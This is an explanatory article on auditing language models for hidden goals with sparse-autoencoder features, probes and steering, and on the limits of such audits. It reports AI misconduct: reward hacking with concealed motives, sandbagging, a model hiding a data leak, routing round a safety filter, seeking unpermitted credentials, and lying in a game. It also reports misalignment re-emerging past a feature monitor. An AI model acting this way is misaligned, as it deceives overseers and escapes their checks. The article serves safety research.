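# Goals that feature-based audits can miss: distributed, nonlinear and cross-layer encodings in neural networks

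## What a feature-based audit checks and what it assumes

A feature-based audit is a search for hidden goals inside a trained neural network. The auditor breaks the network's internal activity into many simple components, labels each one, and looks for labels that suggest the network favours outcomes its developers did not intend. The method comes from mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to explain a network's behaviour by the computations that produce it. Auditors use it because behaviour alone can be misleading. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists deception of users, deliberate underperformance on tests and answers tailored to the user's beliefs among the things that studying inputs and outputs may fail to reveal.

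If an audit finds a goal, the auditor can test that specific finding, but the value of finding none depends on how networks encode goals, which researchers disagree about.

### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A language model receives text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. Most current models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. At each token position the model holds a vector, usually of several thousand numbers, and every layer adds something to it. This running vector is the residual stream. If $h_\ell$ is the stream at one position when it enters layer $\ell$, then

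$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + a_\ell + m_\ell .$$

Here $a_\ell$ is the combined output of the layer's attention heads. An attention head assigns a weight to each earlier position and brings in information from those positions in proportion to the weights, which is how information about a noun can reach a later pronoun that refers to it. The other term, $m_\ell$, is the output of a block of simple units called neurons, which processes each position separately. Each layer adds its output to the stream, so the stream at layer 20 is the sum of the original token's vector and the outputs of all earlier layers.

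An activation is the vector at one layer and one position. An auditor with access to the model can record every activation exactly, so the hard part is interpreting them. Single neurons are a poor unit for this because they respond to mixtures of unrelated things. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes one neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

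### Directions, and more concepts than dimensions

Most interpretability work therefore looks for directions in the activation space instead of neurons. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a concept corresponds to a fixed direction and its strength to a coefficient, so that an activation is a weighted sum:

$$f(x) = z_1(x)\,a_1 + z_2(x)\,a_2 + \dots + z_m(x)\,a_m .$$

If $a_1$ is the direction for cats, $z_1(x)$ is the degree to which the text $x$ is about cats. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) split the idea into two properties: the activation decomposes into parts that one can understand separately, and each part is a direction. They stress that the concepts are almost certainly nonlinear functions of the input, and that only the step from concepts to activation vector is linear. They expect this format because a typical layer begins with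 a linear function, so a neuron in the next layer can pick out a concept stored along a direction in a single step, which it could not do with a nonlinear code.

The same property makes linear probes work. A linear probe is a vector $b_i$, fitted on examples with known labels, whose inner product with the activation should approximate $z_i$. Written out,

$$\langle b_i, f(x)\rangle = z_i\langle b_i, a_i\rangle + \sum_{j\neq i} z_j\langle b_i, a_j\rangle ,$$

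and the sum on the right is interference from every other concept that happens to be present.

Some interference is hard to avoid if the model stores more concepts than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. A space of $n$ dimensions can hold only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but exponentially many nearly perpendicular ones. Overlap between rare concepts causes little interference because they seldom occur together. Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to represent five features of differing importance in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

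The number of concepts that can be read from an activation depends on the decoder. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) proved in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* that if at most $k$ of $m$ concepts are active at once, about $k^2\log m$ dimensions are enough for linear probes to read all of them, and that linear probes cannot work with many fewer. A nonlinear decoder needs only about $k\log(m/k)$. So a concept can be stored as a direction in the activation even when no linear probe can read it accurately. Much of the literature conflates being stored as a direction with being readable by a linear probe.

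### The sparse autoencoder

A probe needs a concept to look for. An auditor who does not know what the goal is would like the directions without having to name them first, and the usual tool for this is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) casts the task as sparse dictionary learning: find a set of directions such that every activation is approximately a sum of a few of them. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied to Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, an encoder turns the activation $\mathbf{x}$ into $F$ non-negative numbers,

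$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \text{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{e}_i\cdot\mathbf{x} + t_i\right),$$

where training sets the vector $\mathbf{e}_i$ and the offset $t_i$, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. A decoder then rebuilds the activation from a constant vector $\mathbf{d}_0$ and one direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ for each dictionary entry,

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{d}_0 + f_1(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_1 + \dots + f_F(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_F,$$

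and training minimises the average over many activations of

$$\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda\sum_i \|\mathbf{d}_i\|_2\, f_i(\mathbf{x}) .$$

The first term measures the error of the reconstruction. The second grows with the total activity of the dictionary, so training drives most of the $f_i$ to zero on any given token. Each decoder vector $\mathbf{d}_i$, together with its activation strength $f_i$, is one SAE feature. (Many papers say "feature" both for this object and for the concept it may or may not match, which causes a good deal of confusion.)

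Researchers have since varied the sparsity rule. *LangFIR* (2026) describes two common alternatives: Top-K SAEs keep only the $K$ largest activations, and JumpReLU SAEs apply a learned threshold to each activation. The basic design has lasted, though, and *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) still presents the penalty on total activity as its example. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) suggests thinking of a trained SAE as a large set of linear probes whose labels are unknown.

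### The audit in order

The auditor first runs the model on a large body of text and saves the activations, typically from one layer. Templeton and colleagues used the residual stream halfway through the model, where they expected to find abstract concepts. The choice of text can affect which features the SAE learns. Sharkey and colleagues report a case in which SAEs trained on ordinary pretraining text generally had no good feature for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat-formatted text did.

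Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. In each, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In the largest, about 65% of the features were dead, meaning they never fired over a sample of ten million tokens.

To label a feature, a person or, more often, another language model usually reads the passages on which it fires most strongly and proposes a description. Templeton and colleagues checked a few such descriptions by having Claude 3 Opus score roughly a thousand activations of each feature against its description. The strongest activations of their "Golden Gate Bridge" feature were essentially all references to the bridge. These labels are still guesses, and they can depend on the examples used. Sharkey and colleagues cite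 an experiment on the language model BERT in which annotators gave the same direction very different meanings depending on which dataset the examples came from.

Once the features are labeled, the auditor searches for any related to a goal, such as deception, power-seeking or an unexplained interest in pleasing a grader. Such features also appear in ordinary models. Templeton and colleagues found features for lying and treacherous turns, and cautioned that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different.

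That is why the last stage is causal. In feature steering the auditor clamps one feature to a chosen value $\alpha$ while the model runs, which amounts to replacing the activation with

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \left(\alpha - f_i(\mathbf{x})\right)\mathbf{d}_i .$$

Setting $\alpha = 0$ ablates the feature by removing its contribution. If raising the feature brings out the suspected behaviour and removing it makes the behaviour disappear, there is some reason to trust the label. A probe alone doesn't provide this evidence, because it detects correlation, and a network may carry information that it never uses. The procedure can work. In a 2025 auditing game, SAE features helped investigators find an objective that other researchers had deliberately trained into a model.

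### From "no such feature" to "no such goal"

If the auditor instead goes through the whole list and finds nothing suspicious, they must make four assumptions to conclude that the model has no hidden goal.

One assumption is that each concept has a single direction. If a model stores a quantity along a curve, an SAE can only cover the curve with many short straight pieces, each with its own narrow label, and no single feature represents the whole curve. Sharkey and colleagues consider the claim that all features are one-dimensional refuted, and they cite work that found the strong form of the linear hypothesis false for some models. They also report that an SAE's reconstruction errors are partly predictable from the activation, which suggests that the dictionary leaves out something structured rather than noise.

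The auditor also assumes that the signal is strong enough to earn its own SAE feature. The loss function shows what "enough" means. Take a concept with a unit-length direction, perpendicular to everything else, that appears on a fraction $p$ of tokens with strength $s$. Without a dictionary entry it adds $s^2$ to the loss whenever it appears. With an entry of activation $c$ it adds $(s-c)^2 + \lambda c$, which is smallest at $c = s - \lambda/2$. A concept weaker than $\lambda/2$ therefore gets no activation at all, and a stronger one lowers the average loss by only

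$$p\,(s-\lambda/2)^2 .$$

The calculation is idealised, but it shows that a dictionary of limited size will use its entries for features that are frequent and strong. If a goal works through a hundred weak effects, each in different circumstances, then each effect is both rare and weak. If the hundred always fired together, their sum would be one direction and the SAE could learn it. Even if some of the separate effects made it into the dictionary, each would have its own harmless label. The largest dictionaries still leave much out. *Scaling Monosemanticity* states that the researchers do not believe they found anywhere near "all the features" in the one layer they concentrated on. Sharkey and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4 ran on the reconstructions of a 16-million-entry dictionary and predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its computing power.

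A feature-based audit covers only the layer from which the auditor collected activations, and a computation that the model spreads over several layers or attention heads may not be complete there. Templeton and colleagues chose the residual stream partly for this reason. The stream adds up the outputs of all earlier layers, so it may combine pieces scattered across them, but at the chosen layer it does not yet include what later layers add.

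Finally, the auditor assumes that the network represents its goal as an identifiable internal variable and uses that variable to choose its actions. A network whose behaviour comes from many heuristics, narrow rules that each push the output one way on certain inputs, may have no such variable. The other three assumptions concern the form and location of a signal, but if this one fails, there is no signal of the kind the auditor is looking for, and a better dictionary would not help.

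### Represented objectives and ascribed goals

The distinction behind that last assumption goes back at least to Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". This definition concerns a system's internal structure, so behaviour does not settle whether the system is an optimizer. A bottle cap, for example, keeps water in the bottle but is not an optimizer, because it runs no search and the optimizing was done by the person who designed it.

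When training produces a network that is itself an optimizer, Hubinger and colleagues call the criterion it optimizes for its mesa-objective. They distinguish this from the behavioural objective, which is the goal that an ideal observer would infer from the system's actions alone. Every system has a behavioural objective, though it may be as trivial as "behave like a bottle cap" in the case of a bottle cap.

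Their maze example shows why auditors want to look inside a network. An agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward throughout training, and lead to different behavior only when the doors turn blue and other red objects appear. An auditor who found the objective in the agent's activations could tell beforehand which goal it had learned.

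But an agent could reach red things by habit, by turning towards red patches, following the left-hand wall and avoiding corridors it has just left. If it also ended up at the red objects in the altered mazes, an observer would ascribe to it the goal of reaching red things and could predict its behaviour quite well from that goal. An SAE trained on its activations might return features correctly labelled "red patch on the left" and "wall on the left". These look harmless, so the auditor would pass the agent, even though its whole collection of habits encodes the goal.

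Hubinger and colleagues' main safety concern is systems that search internally, because these can do things their training never selected for directly. Evolution, for example, produced plants that follow heuristics and humans whose brains pursue goals, and humans went on to build computers. A system that only follows heuristics would then be less dangerous, since it should break down in unfamiliar situations. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that part of this argument rests on the assumption that internal search provides enough structure for coherent objectives, and they add in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is either necessary or sufficient.

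### The strong feature hypothesis and its defenders

Lewis Smith's *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* makes the fullest case against treating a catalogue of features as a description of the model. Smith, who worked on SAEs as a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, wrote it in a personal capacity. He separates a weak linear representation hypothesis (some or many of the features a network uses are directions) from a strong one (all or nearly all are). He grants the weak form, for which he thinks there is considerable evidence, but does not grant the strong one. A safety argument that relies on listing a model's features needs the strong form and a further premise, that each direction has a single meaning a human can understand in isolation. A large enough catalogue is a complete account of the network only if both are true.

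Smith disputes the premise about meaning with the example of a program's loop counter. The counter has a simple, definite role in the computation but corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output, so an auditor who labels features by the texts that activate them would struggle to identify it. A larger dictionary may not solve the problem either. A model that stores three colours and three shapes has six underlying directions, but an SAE with spare capacity may learn nine entries, one for each combination of colour and shape. In the limit, it can memorise one entry per data point.

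His other argument is about tacit knowledge, which a system can use without representing it explicitly. He takes the distinction between explicit and tacit representation from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A chess player may picture the board, but choosing a move in the picture is the same problem as choosing one on the board. Another picture would only repeat the problem, so at some point the player must rely on dispositions that work without a further representation. The chess program AlphaZero may prefer one move to another because of a deep search through continuations, in which case no part of the system needs to represent the reason. Similarly, a bacterium pursues reproductive fitness effectively without representing it.

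Of the last two examples, the bacterium is the harder case for an audit. AlphaZero's reason for a particular move may be tacit, but its search still scores positions by how likely they are to lead to a win, and that score is the sort of variable an auditor hopes to find. The chess example is therefore a reason to doubt that a catalogue can be complete, but it gives little reason to doubt that an audit can find goals.

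*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) offers the most substantial defence of feature-based decomposition so far. It assumes the linear hypothesis, adds conditions on sparsity and variety, and proves that the decomposition is then essentially unique: any smaller dictionary that describes the activations exactly must sometimes use at least twice as many features for one input. The paper also derives testable predictions. One is that larger SAEs should recover the same underlying features as smaller ones, then add less prevalent ones. In two large embedding models (models that turn a text into a single vector), about 70% of the features in SAEs of size 4,000 had matches in every larger size up to 131,000. Some broad features disappeared as dictionaries grew, splitting into narrower ones, but reappeared at still larger sizes.

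This answers the complaint that SAE features are artefacts of dictionary size, but it does much less to address the auditor's worry. The theorems assume that activations are sparse sums of directions, so they cannot show that nothing important takes another form. Features can be stable even when they miss a good deal of the computation. The ordering result strengthens the concern about weak signals, because a goal that is rarely active would be among the last things a growing dictionary recovers.

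A defender of feature-based audits can also cite the efficiency argument of Elhage and colleagues, that a network should store what it needs to act on in the form its next layer can most easily use. That seems right for a goal the network uses often. The argument is weak for a goal that exists only as a pattern across many separate habits, because no part of the network then uses the goal itself. Smith himself thinks explicit representations of worrying things may well exist, and that searching for them with SAEs is sensible if one wants examples rather than guarantees.

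### Why absence is harder to show than presence

One well-tested feature is enough to show that a model has a hidden goal, even if much of the model remains unexplained or other goals take other forms. To show that a model has no hidden goal, the auditor needs all four assumptions to hold, as well as a nearly complete dictionary, accurate labels, and texts on which such a goal would have been active.

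Suppose an audit has probability $q$ of finding a goal-related feature when a model has a hidden goal, and never raises a false alarm. A clean result then multiplies the odds of a hidden goal by $1-q$. This reduces the odds tenfold if $q = 0.9$, but only by a fifth if $q = 0.2$. Researchers can estimate $q$ on models in which they planted a behaviour. To estimate it for goals that arise in ordinary training, they would need confirmed cases of such goals. For these goals, $q$ may be lower than the planted cases suggest if any of the four assumptions fails.

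Neel Nanda, also of Google DeepMind, works on interpretability himself and reached a similar conclusion in May 2025, contrary to a view he had once held. He argued that interpretability is unlikely to give highly reliable assurance about very capable systems, even if they don't try to hide anything. He reasoned that tools such as SAEs have errors and "often miss things", that researchers have no ground truth for measuring progress, and that nobody knows whether they would need to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model before declaring it free of deception. His forecast covers future research as well as current tools, and he was not very confident in it. He also held that behavioural tests have equally deep problems. He recommended combining imperfect methods that make different errors, with probes that need little compute as one early filter among several.

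Nanda also described models as having some clean, interpretable structure and a long, messy tail of odd heuristics and half-learned behaviours. He guessed that important capabilities, including deception, belong to the clean part, but said he could not be sure.

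## A hidden objective that SAE features helped to find

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a test of whether auditors could find a model's hidden objective. One group of researchers trained a language model to pursue such an objective, then gave it to four teams who did not know how it had been trained. Three teams found the objective, some of them with the help of SAE features. But the model was an unusually favourable case for this kind of audit.

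### How the researchers planted the objective

The objective concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method of training chatbots. A second AI, the reward model, learns to imitate human judgements and scores the chatbot's responses. Training then makes high-scoring responses more likely. If the reward model makes systematic errors, a chatbot can score well by exploiting them instead of being helpful.

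The researchers invented 52 such errors. One is that reward models give high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate, even a recipe for an omelette. They first trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on AI-written documents that presented all 52 errors as real, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited the remaining five, as well as new errors that it was told about only at test time. The behaviours have nothing in common except that reward models supposedly score them highly, so Anthropic concludes that the model's objective is to get high scores. Forty-seven separate habits would not explain why the model exploited the other errors, though its behaviour alone doesn't show how it stores the objective.

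By default, the model readily admitted that it wanted high scores, which would have made the audit too easy. The researchers therefore also trained it to conceal its reasons, partly by teaching it that reward models penalise such admissions.

### How three teams found it

Each team began with an open-ended investigation. It then received one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its cause and list other behaviours with the same cause. The teams had different levels of access to the model and its data. Only three of the four could examine a representative sample of the training data.

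Most of the methods the teams tried needed no access to activations. They chatted with the model and noted oddities, such as chocolate in a sushi recipe. When asked to rate its traits, the model gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. Some auditors wrote the start of the model's answer as notes from a hidden scratchpad, and the model sometimes continued with a reminder not to mention reward models.

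Teams made their breakthrough when they found the small part of the training data that described the reward-model errors. They could then get the full list of errors by reading the documents or by asking the model what it knew about the subject. The team without the training data was the only one that failed. Anthropic calls data access crucial in this game but advises against drawing strong conclusions from the relative performance of four teams.

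### What the features added

The fastest team located the documents after 90 minutes of work by one researcher. The researcher gave the model sentences such as "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the features that activated. One of these features fired most strongly on training text about reward model errors.

The SAE was convenient but not necessary for this step, which at first looked like a way to extract knowledge that the model was concealing. The researchers later searched the training data with the same sentence using a simpler method, semantic search, which ranks documents by how close their meaning is to a query. It found the relevant documents equally well. Both the sentence and the documents are about unintended behaviour in AI systems, so a search engine can connect them without access to the audited model.

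The SAE was more useful when the auditor started from an example of the odd behaviour. A semantic search for the chocolate omelette recipe returns other recipes, but the features active while the model writes that recipe include some about reward-model errors as well as many about cooking. By switching these features on and off, the researchers found that they partly caused the model to add chocolate. This is much stronger evidence than a suspicious label, but the auditor must already have noticed that the recipe is strange.

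Anthropic draws a modest conclusion: the work does not yet establish whether interpretability adds value to audits in practice.

### Why this objective was visible

The experiment shows that the model had features for reward-model errors and that these features affected its behaviour. It doesn't show why the model had them. To find out, the researchers would have needed a comparison model that learned the same behaviour in another way.

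The SAE features most likely helped because the training documents described the errors explicitly. The model had to represent the subject to predict the text, and an auditor could label the feature by reading the same text. If the researchers had rewarded all 52 behaviours without mentioning reward models, the model might have learned 52 separate habits, with features for chocolate and recipes but none that connected the habits. Anthropic acknowledges part of this difficulty, noting that auditors of a real model cannot expect a small set of documents to explain what is wrong with it.

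The objective was probably also easier to find because it acted strongly and in many contexts, and SAE training favours such signals. Its topic was easy to name as well, so an auditor would notice a chatbot feature labelled "errors of reward models" but might dismiss a slight preference for one style of argument as ordinary.

However, even an easily named objective can be hard to pick out of a dictionary. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, planted three objectives in each of two models, Mistral and Qwen. The models learned to promote a fictional dessert brand, Ptolemaic epicycles or the Flying Spaghetti Monster. On Mistral, an SAE trained on the audited model failed to rank the planted objective first. So did a crosscoder, a dictionary trained jointly on two models to compare them.

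Wu and Che's own method compares the audited model with several others. They train one dictionary of 65,536 features on four reference models and keep it fixed. For a new model with activation $h_\star(x)$ on text $x$, they fit only a linear decoder $D_\star$, which predicts $h_\star(x)$ from the activations $z_A(x)$ of the shared features when the reference models read the same text. They then train a separate SAE on the remainder,

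$$r_\star(x) = h_\star(x) - D_\star z_A(x) .$$

In all six runs, three on each model, the planted objective ranked first among the features of the remainder, the part of the activations that the shared dictionary left unexplained. An intervention at run time reduced the planted behaviour to zero without affecting controls. However, the remainder was large, at 59% of the variance in Mistral's activations and 73% in Qwen's. If the reference models all had the same undesirable goal, the shared features could capture it, and it would no longer stand out.

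A later auditing game was less encouraging about using SAEs in practice. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), the auditors looked for models that deliberately underperformed on tests. They did not use SAEs, because training one for every model would have taken too much time. When the researchers examined features afterwards, they found that in one of the underperforming models, a feature labelled "The assistant acknowledging potential for incorrect information" was more active on evaluations than in ordinary chat. They considered such features weak evidence at most, and disagreed about whether SAEs would have helped the auditors.

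### Persona features and emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is a second case in which features worked well, and one where nobody wrote documents describing the final behaviour. Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025 that GPT-4o trained to write insecure code also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) got the same effect by training models on bad advice in eight domains, including health, law and car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, one model trained on wrong car advice suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

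To find the cause, they compared the model's features before and after this training, a form of model diffing. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of GPT-4o, using pretraining text, and measured how much each feature's average activation rose on 44 test questions. They then steered GPT-4o separately with each of the 1,000 or so features that rose most, adding a multiple of that feature's decoder vector at every token. They adjusted the strength so that no more than 10% of the answers became incoherent, and kept the ten features that controlled misalignment most strongly.

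The most effective feature, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, activates on quotations from morally questionable characters and on prompts that try to bypass a chatbot's restrictions by giving it a persona. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed such answers. The change in its activation perfectly separated the aligned from the misaligned models in their sample. Several of the other nine features concern sarcasm, such as satirical bad advice.

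Wang and colleagues propose that GPT-4o learned many personas during pretraining, some of them malicious, and that training on bad advice strengthens the malicious ones because they make bad advice more likely. The model then also shows those personas' other behaviour. Two papers support this account. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models and raised the misalignment rate of aligned models to as much as 62% by steering single features. They then searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and found recurring stories of villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies the relevant directions before any misaligning training and compares interventions on them with interventions on random directions.

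If this is right, emergent misalignment resembles the auditing game more closely than it first appears. The training examples contained only bad code or bad advice, but pretraining text had described malicious characters at length, so fine-tuning could draw on a concept that the model already had and that a human reader can name.

The behaviour still did not come from a single feature. Steering with the toxic persona feature made the model recommend illegal acts more often but did not increase its factual errors, while steering with a sarcasm feature did produce factual errors. Models trained on different bad datasets misbehaved in different ways, and no model's pattern of misbehaviour matched the pattern that any one feature produced.

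The toxic persona feature also gave an early warning of misalignment. It was already noticeably more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although the misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment appeared at 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code. The feature was also more active in a model trained to cheat on coding tasks. That model scored zero on the main misalignment test but was more deceptive in other tests.

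Wang and colleagues explain that this audit was fairly easy because they already knew what misbehaviour to look for, and had questions that elicited it and an automatic grader that detected it. They also had the model from just before a short, narrow round of training, so the misaligned features were likely to be among those that changed most. When they repeated the first step without the test questions, comparing activations only on the training examples, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features still ranked in the top 100. An auditor could perhaps have found these features by reading the labels of the top 100, but would have had no known misbehaviour to test their effects against.

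### Blocking the persona features during training

Steering shows that a feature can produce a behaviour, but the model may have other ways of producing it. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) tested this in *BLOCK-EM* by preventing training from strengthening the features that seemed responsible.

They worked with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model with 32 layers, and an SAE on layer 20. They compared the original model with one trained on bad financial advice, and chose 20 features that could both induce misalignment in the first and reduce it in the second. Let $K^+$ be the chosen features that rise in the misaligned model, $K^-$ those that fall, and $f_k^{\text{base}}$ the activation of feature $k$ in a frozen copy of the original. During a new round of training they added the penalty

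$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{block}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k\in K^+}\text{ReLU}\left(f_k - f_k^{\text{base}}\right)^2 + \sum_{k\in K^-}\text{ReLU}\left(f_k^{\text{base}} - f_k\right)^2\right],$$

multiplied by a strength $\lambda$. The penalty is zero unless a chosen feature moves in the direction associated with misalignment. The model was still supposed to learn to give bad financial advice, but without becoming malicious on other subjects.

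After one pass through the training data without the penalty, 40% of answers to the held-out test questions were misaligned. This fell to 21% with $\lambda = 1{,}000$ and to 2.8% with $\lambda = 100{,}000$, though 12% of answers were incoherent at the higher setting. Blocking the same 20 features also reduced misalignment from other kinds of bad training. At $\lambda = 13{,}000$, averaged over six domains, it reduced misalignment by 93%, while incoherence rose by 2.72 percentage points and performance on the intended task fell by about 4%.

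Misalignment fell sharply once Ustaomeroglu and Qu blocked about 13 features, but blocking only the three added after the tenth had a weak effect. The features therefore seem to work collectively, so an auditor who tested each one alone could underestimate their combined effect.

The misalignment then came back with longer training, even under strong penalties. After two passes at $\lambda = 3{,}000$, about 32% of answers were misaligned. The penalty stayed near zero throughout, so the 20 features had not risen again, at least on the training text, and monitoring only those features on that text would not have revealed the misalignment.

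One explanation Ustaomeroglu and Qu considered was that later layers had learned to restore the behaviour after layer 20, but misalignment returned even when they froze every layer above it. They also had the retrained model write answers while they replaced its layer-20 activation at each new token with the original model's. Misalignment fell to zero, so the changed later layers could not produce it without a signal from layer 20 or earlier. When they searched layer 20 again, they found other features that could steer the behaviour, on average about 60% as effectively as the original set. Blocking both sets kept misalignment consistently lower during long training.

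The most likely explanation is that the earlier layers learned to use other directions within the same layer. The original features may also have changed their meaning during training. Ustaomeroglu and Qu think this is less likely because the SAE still reconstructed the activations well, but good reconstruction doesn't prove that each feature kept its role. The experiment also doesn't show that ordinary training would have used the alternative directions, because here a penalty pushed the model away from the first set. Training against a detector can make the detector unreliable. Still, the alternatives were available, so even a well-tested short list of causal features may not cover every way a model can produce the behaviour.

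### Feature checks in the system cards of 2026

By 2026 Anthropic was also using SAE features to examine models before release. It reports the results in system cards, which describe a new model's capabilities and safety tests. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February, presents SAE features and two other interpretability methods as practical tools for investigating behaviour. Anthropic judged the model's rate of misaligned behaviour to be about as low as its predecessor's, based on a broad assessment that also included automated behavioural audits, reviews of training data and tests of the model's ability to carry out sabotage.

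Many of the detailed case studies in the April card for Claude Mythos Preview start from transcripts in which the model had already done something wrong. In one, a version of the model was not supposed to read certain database records, but an overly broad search returned the answer to its task. It submitted the leaked figure and widened the confidence interval to avoid suspicion. Anthropic found no worrying features active when the model wrote the search, which suggests that the search was an accident. Features related to cheating became active once the answer appeared, and features for strategic manipulation became active while the model chose the interval. The features helped to reconstruct what happened and when, but a reader of the transcript could have caught the deception without them, because the model had written out its reasoning about the interval. Anthropic saw such cover-ups only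 in earlier versions of the model.

In another case, a safety filter stopped the model from writing a dangerous permission setting into a script, and the model planned a way round it. Features for evasion, secrecy and policy violations fired while it wrote the plan, although the text mentioned none of them. A second tool, which describes activations in words, suggested that the model treated the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concludes that the features reflected the model getting round a check, but not a belief that doing so was wrong. An auditor with only the feature labels could easily have inferred that the model intended to deceive.

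Results in the card also complicate the use of steering as a causal test. In one transcript, the model searched for credentials it had no permission to use. Strengthening a feature for unsafe and risky code reduced this behavior because the model more often stopped and refused. Weakening the feature also reduced it, but in that case the model did the task by ordinary means. In some other settings, a moderate increase made the bad action more common and a larger one led to refusals. Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both the idea of the action and a negative association with it. If so, an auditor who tried only one strength could wrongly dismiss the feature as irrelevant.

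Anthropic had more trouble explaining how post-training had changed the model's misbehaviour. Cheating on tasks and excessive initiative had become more common, but the researchers found it hard to attribute these changes to particular features. The effect of steering with a given feature often changed during training, and the features whose activity had shifted most were not clearly those with the largest effects. This is a problem for the kind of model diffing that worked well on emergent misalignment, because it starts by selecting the features that changed most. In some cases, simply searching the text of the training data for key phrases or commands revealed a cause. Anthropic takes this as a sign that at least some of the misbehaviour came from training examples that rewarded very similar actions, rather than from a more general internal mechanism.

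## Strategic lying that labelled deception features did not register

In the audits described so far, features with suggestive labels became active when a model misbehaved. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) had language models play a game that is easiest to win by lying. The models lied, but the SAE features labelled as deception rarely activated, and turning such features up or down almost never made a model honest.

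Four independent researchers did this small, preliminary study with no computing budget. It still deserves attention because an auditor who lists a model's features would normally be reassured to find the deception ones inactive.

### A game that rewards lying

DeLeeuw and colleagues adapted the game from *Secret Hitler*, a board game about hidden loyalties. Three players are Liberals and two are Fascists, and the Fascists win at once if the players elect the secret Fascist Leader as president. The language model, cast as the Fascist Leader, receives a prewritten transcript of the game up to the sixth round, when the other players have nominated it for president and two of them demand to know its party. The rules forbid lying in speeches, but nobody enforces them and a new president can pardon any offence. The model can admit its role and probably lose, or claim to be a Liberal and possibly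 win.

All 38 models lied at least once. Grok 3 had the lowest rate, with two lies in ten trials, while several of the strongest models lied every time. Changing the parties to snails and slugs made no difference for the six models DeLeeuw and colleagues tried. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote in its reasoning that it could lie because the system could not check its claim, which rules out simple confusion about its role.

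The number of trials per model ranged from 2 to 30, so the individual rates mean little. The prompt also begins by telling the model to play ruthlessly to win. The game therefore shows that models lie when someone tells them to win, and DeLeeuw and colleagues accept that it provides no evidence about spontaneous deception. This matters less for testing a detector, since a feature that tracks lying should fire on a lie told under instructions. But a model may treat its speech as a line written for a character, and it is unclear whether a deception feature should fire in that case.

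### Silent features and failed steering

DeLeeuw and colleagues used Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, to look inside a model during the lie. In a dictionary of about 16,000 features, they searched the labels, which another language model had written, for words such as "deception" and "manipulation". One feature, labelled as secrecy in interactions, fired reliably. Features for "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", falsehoods in political speech and misinformation in the news were inactive in most of the examples.

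DeLeeuw and colleagues report neither firing rates nor a comparison with honest answers. Without these, even the secrecy feature is hard to interpret, because every prompt describes a game of secret roles. The obvious control would be to assign the model the Liberal role, so that the same speech would be true.

The deception features also did not fire on transcripts from an earlier study in which GPT-4, acting as a stock trader, hid its insider trading from its managers. Gemma was reading another model's lie rather than telling one, so the features also failed to register deception in a text, at least when the text did not call it deception.

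For steering, they switched to Llama 3.3 70B and a dashboard from the interpretability company Goodfire that can set a feature anywhere from −1 (fully suppressed) to +1 (maximally active). They tried more than 100 hand-picked features related to deception, dishonesty, scheming, identity and similar topics. The model, which led the slugs, kept claiming to be a snail, even when they set a feature labelled "tactical deception and misdirection methods" to either extreme. The dashboard seemed to work, since suppressing a feature for bananas kept the model from mentioning bananas.

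There were three exceptions, which DeLeeuw and colleagues describe in an appendix:

- Suppressing three features at once occasionally prevented the lie, but the model became barely coherent.
- Maximising a feature for articles and linking words in formal declarations produced guilty confessions that resembled public apologies.
- Maximising a feature for people falling for trickery made the model lie on prompts where it had otherwise been honest.

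The last of these partly supports the labels, because a feature with a fitting label could cause lying, though the model could also lie without it. The feature for linking words is a bigger problem for an auditor, who would never have chosen it from its label.

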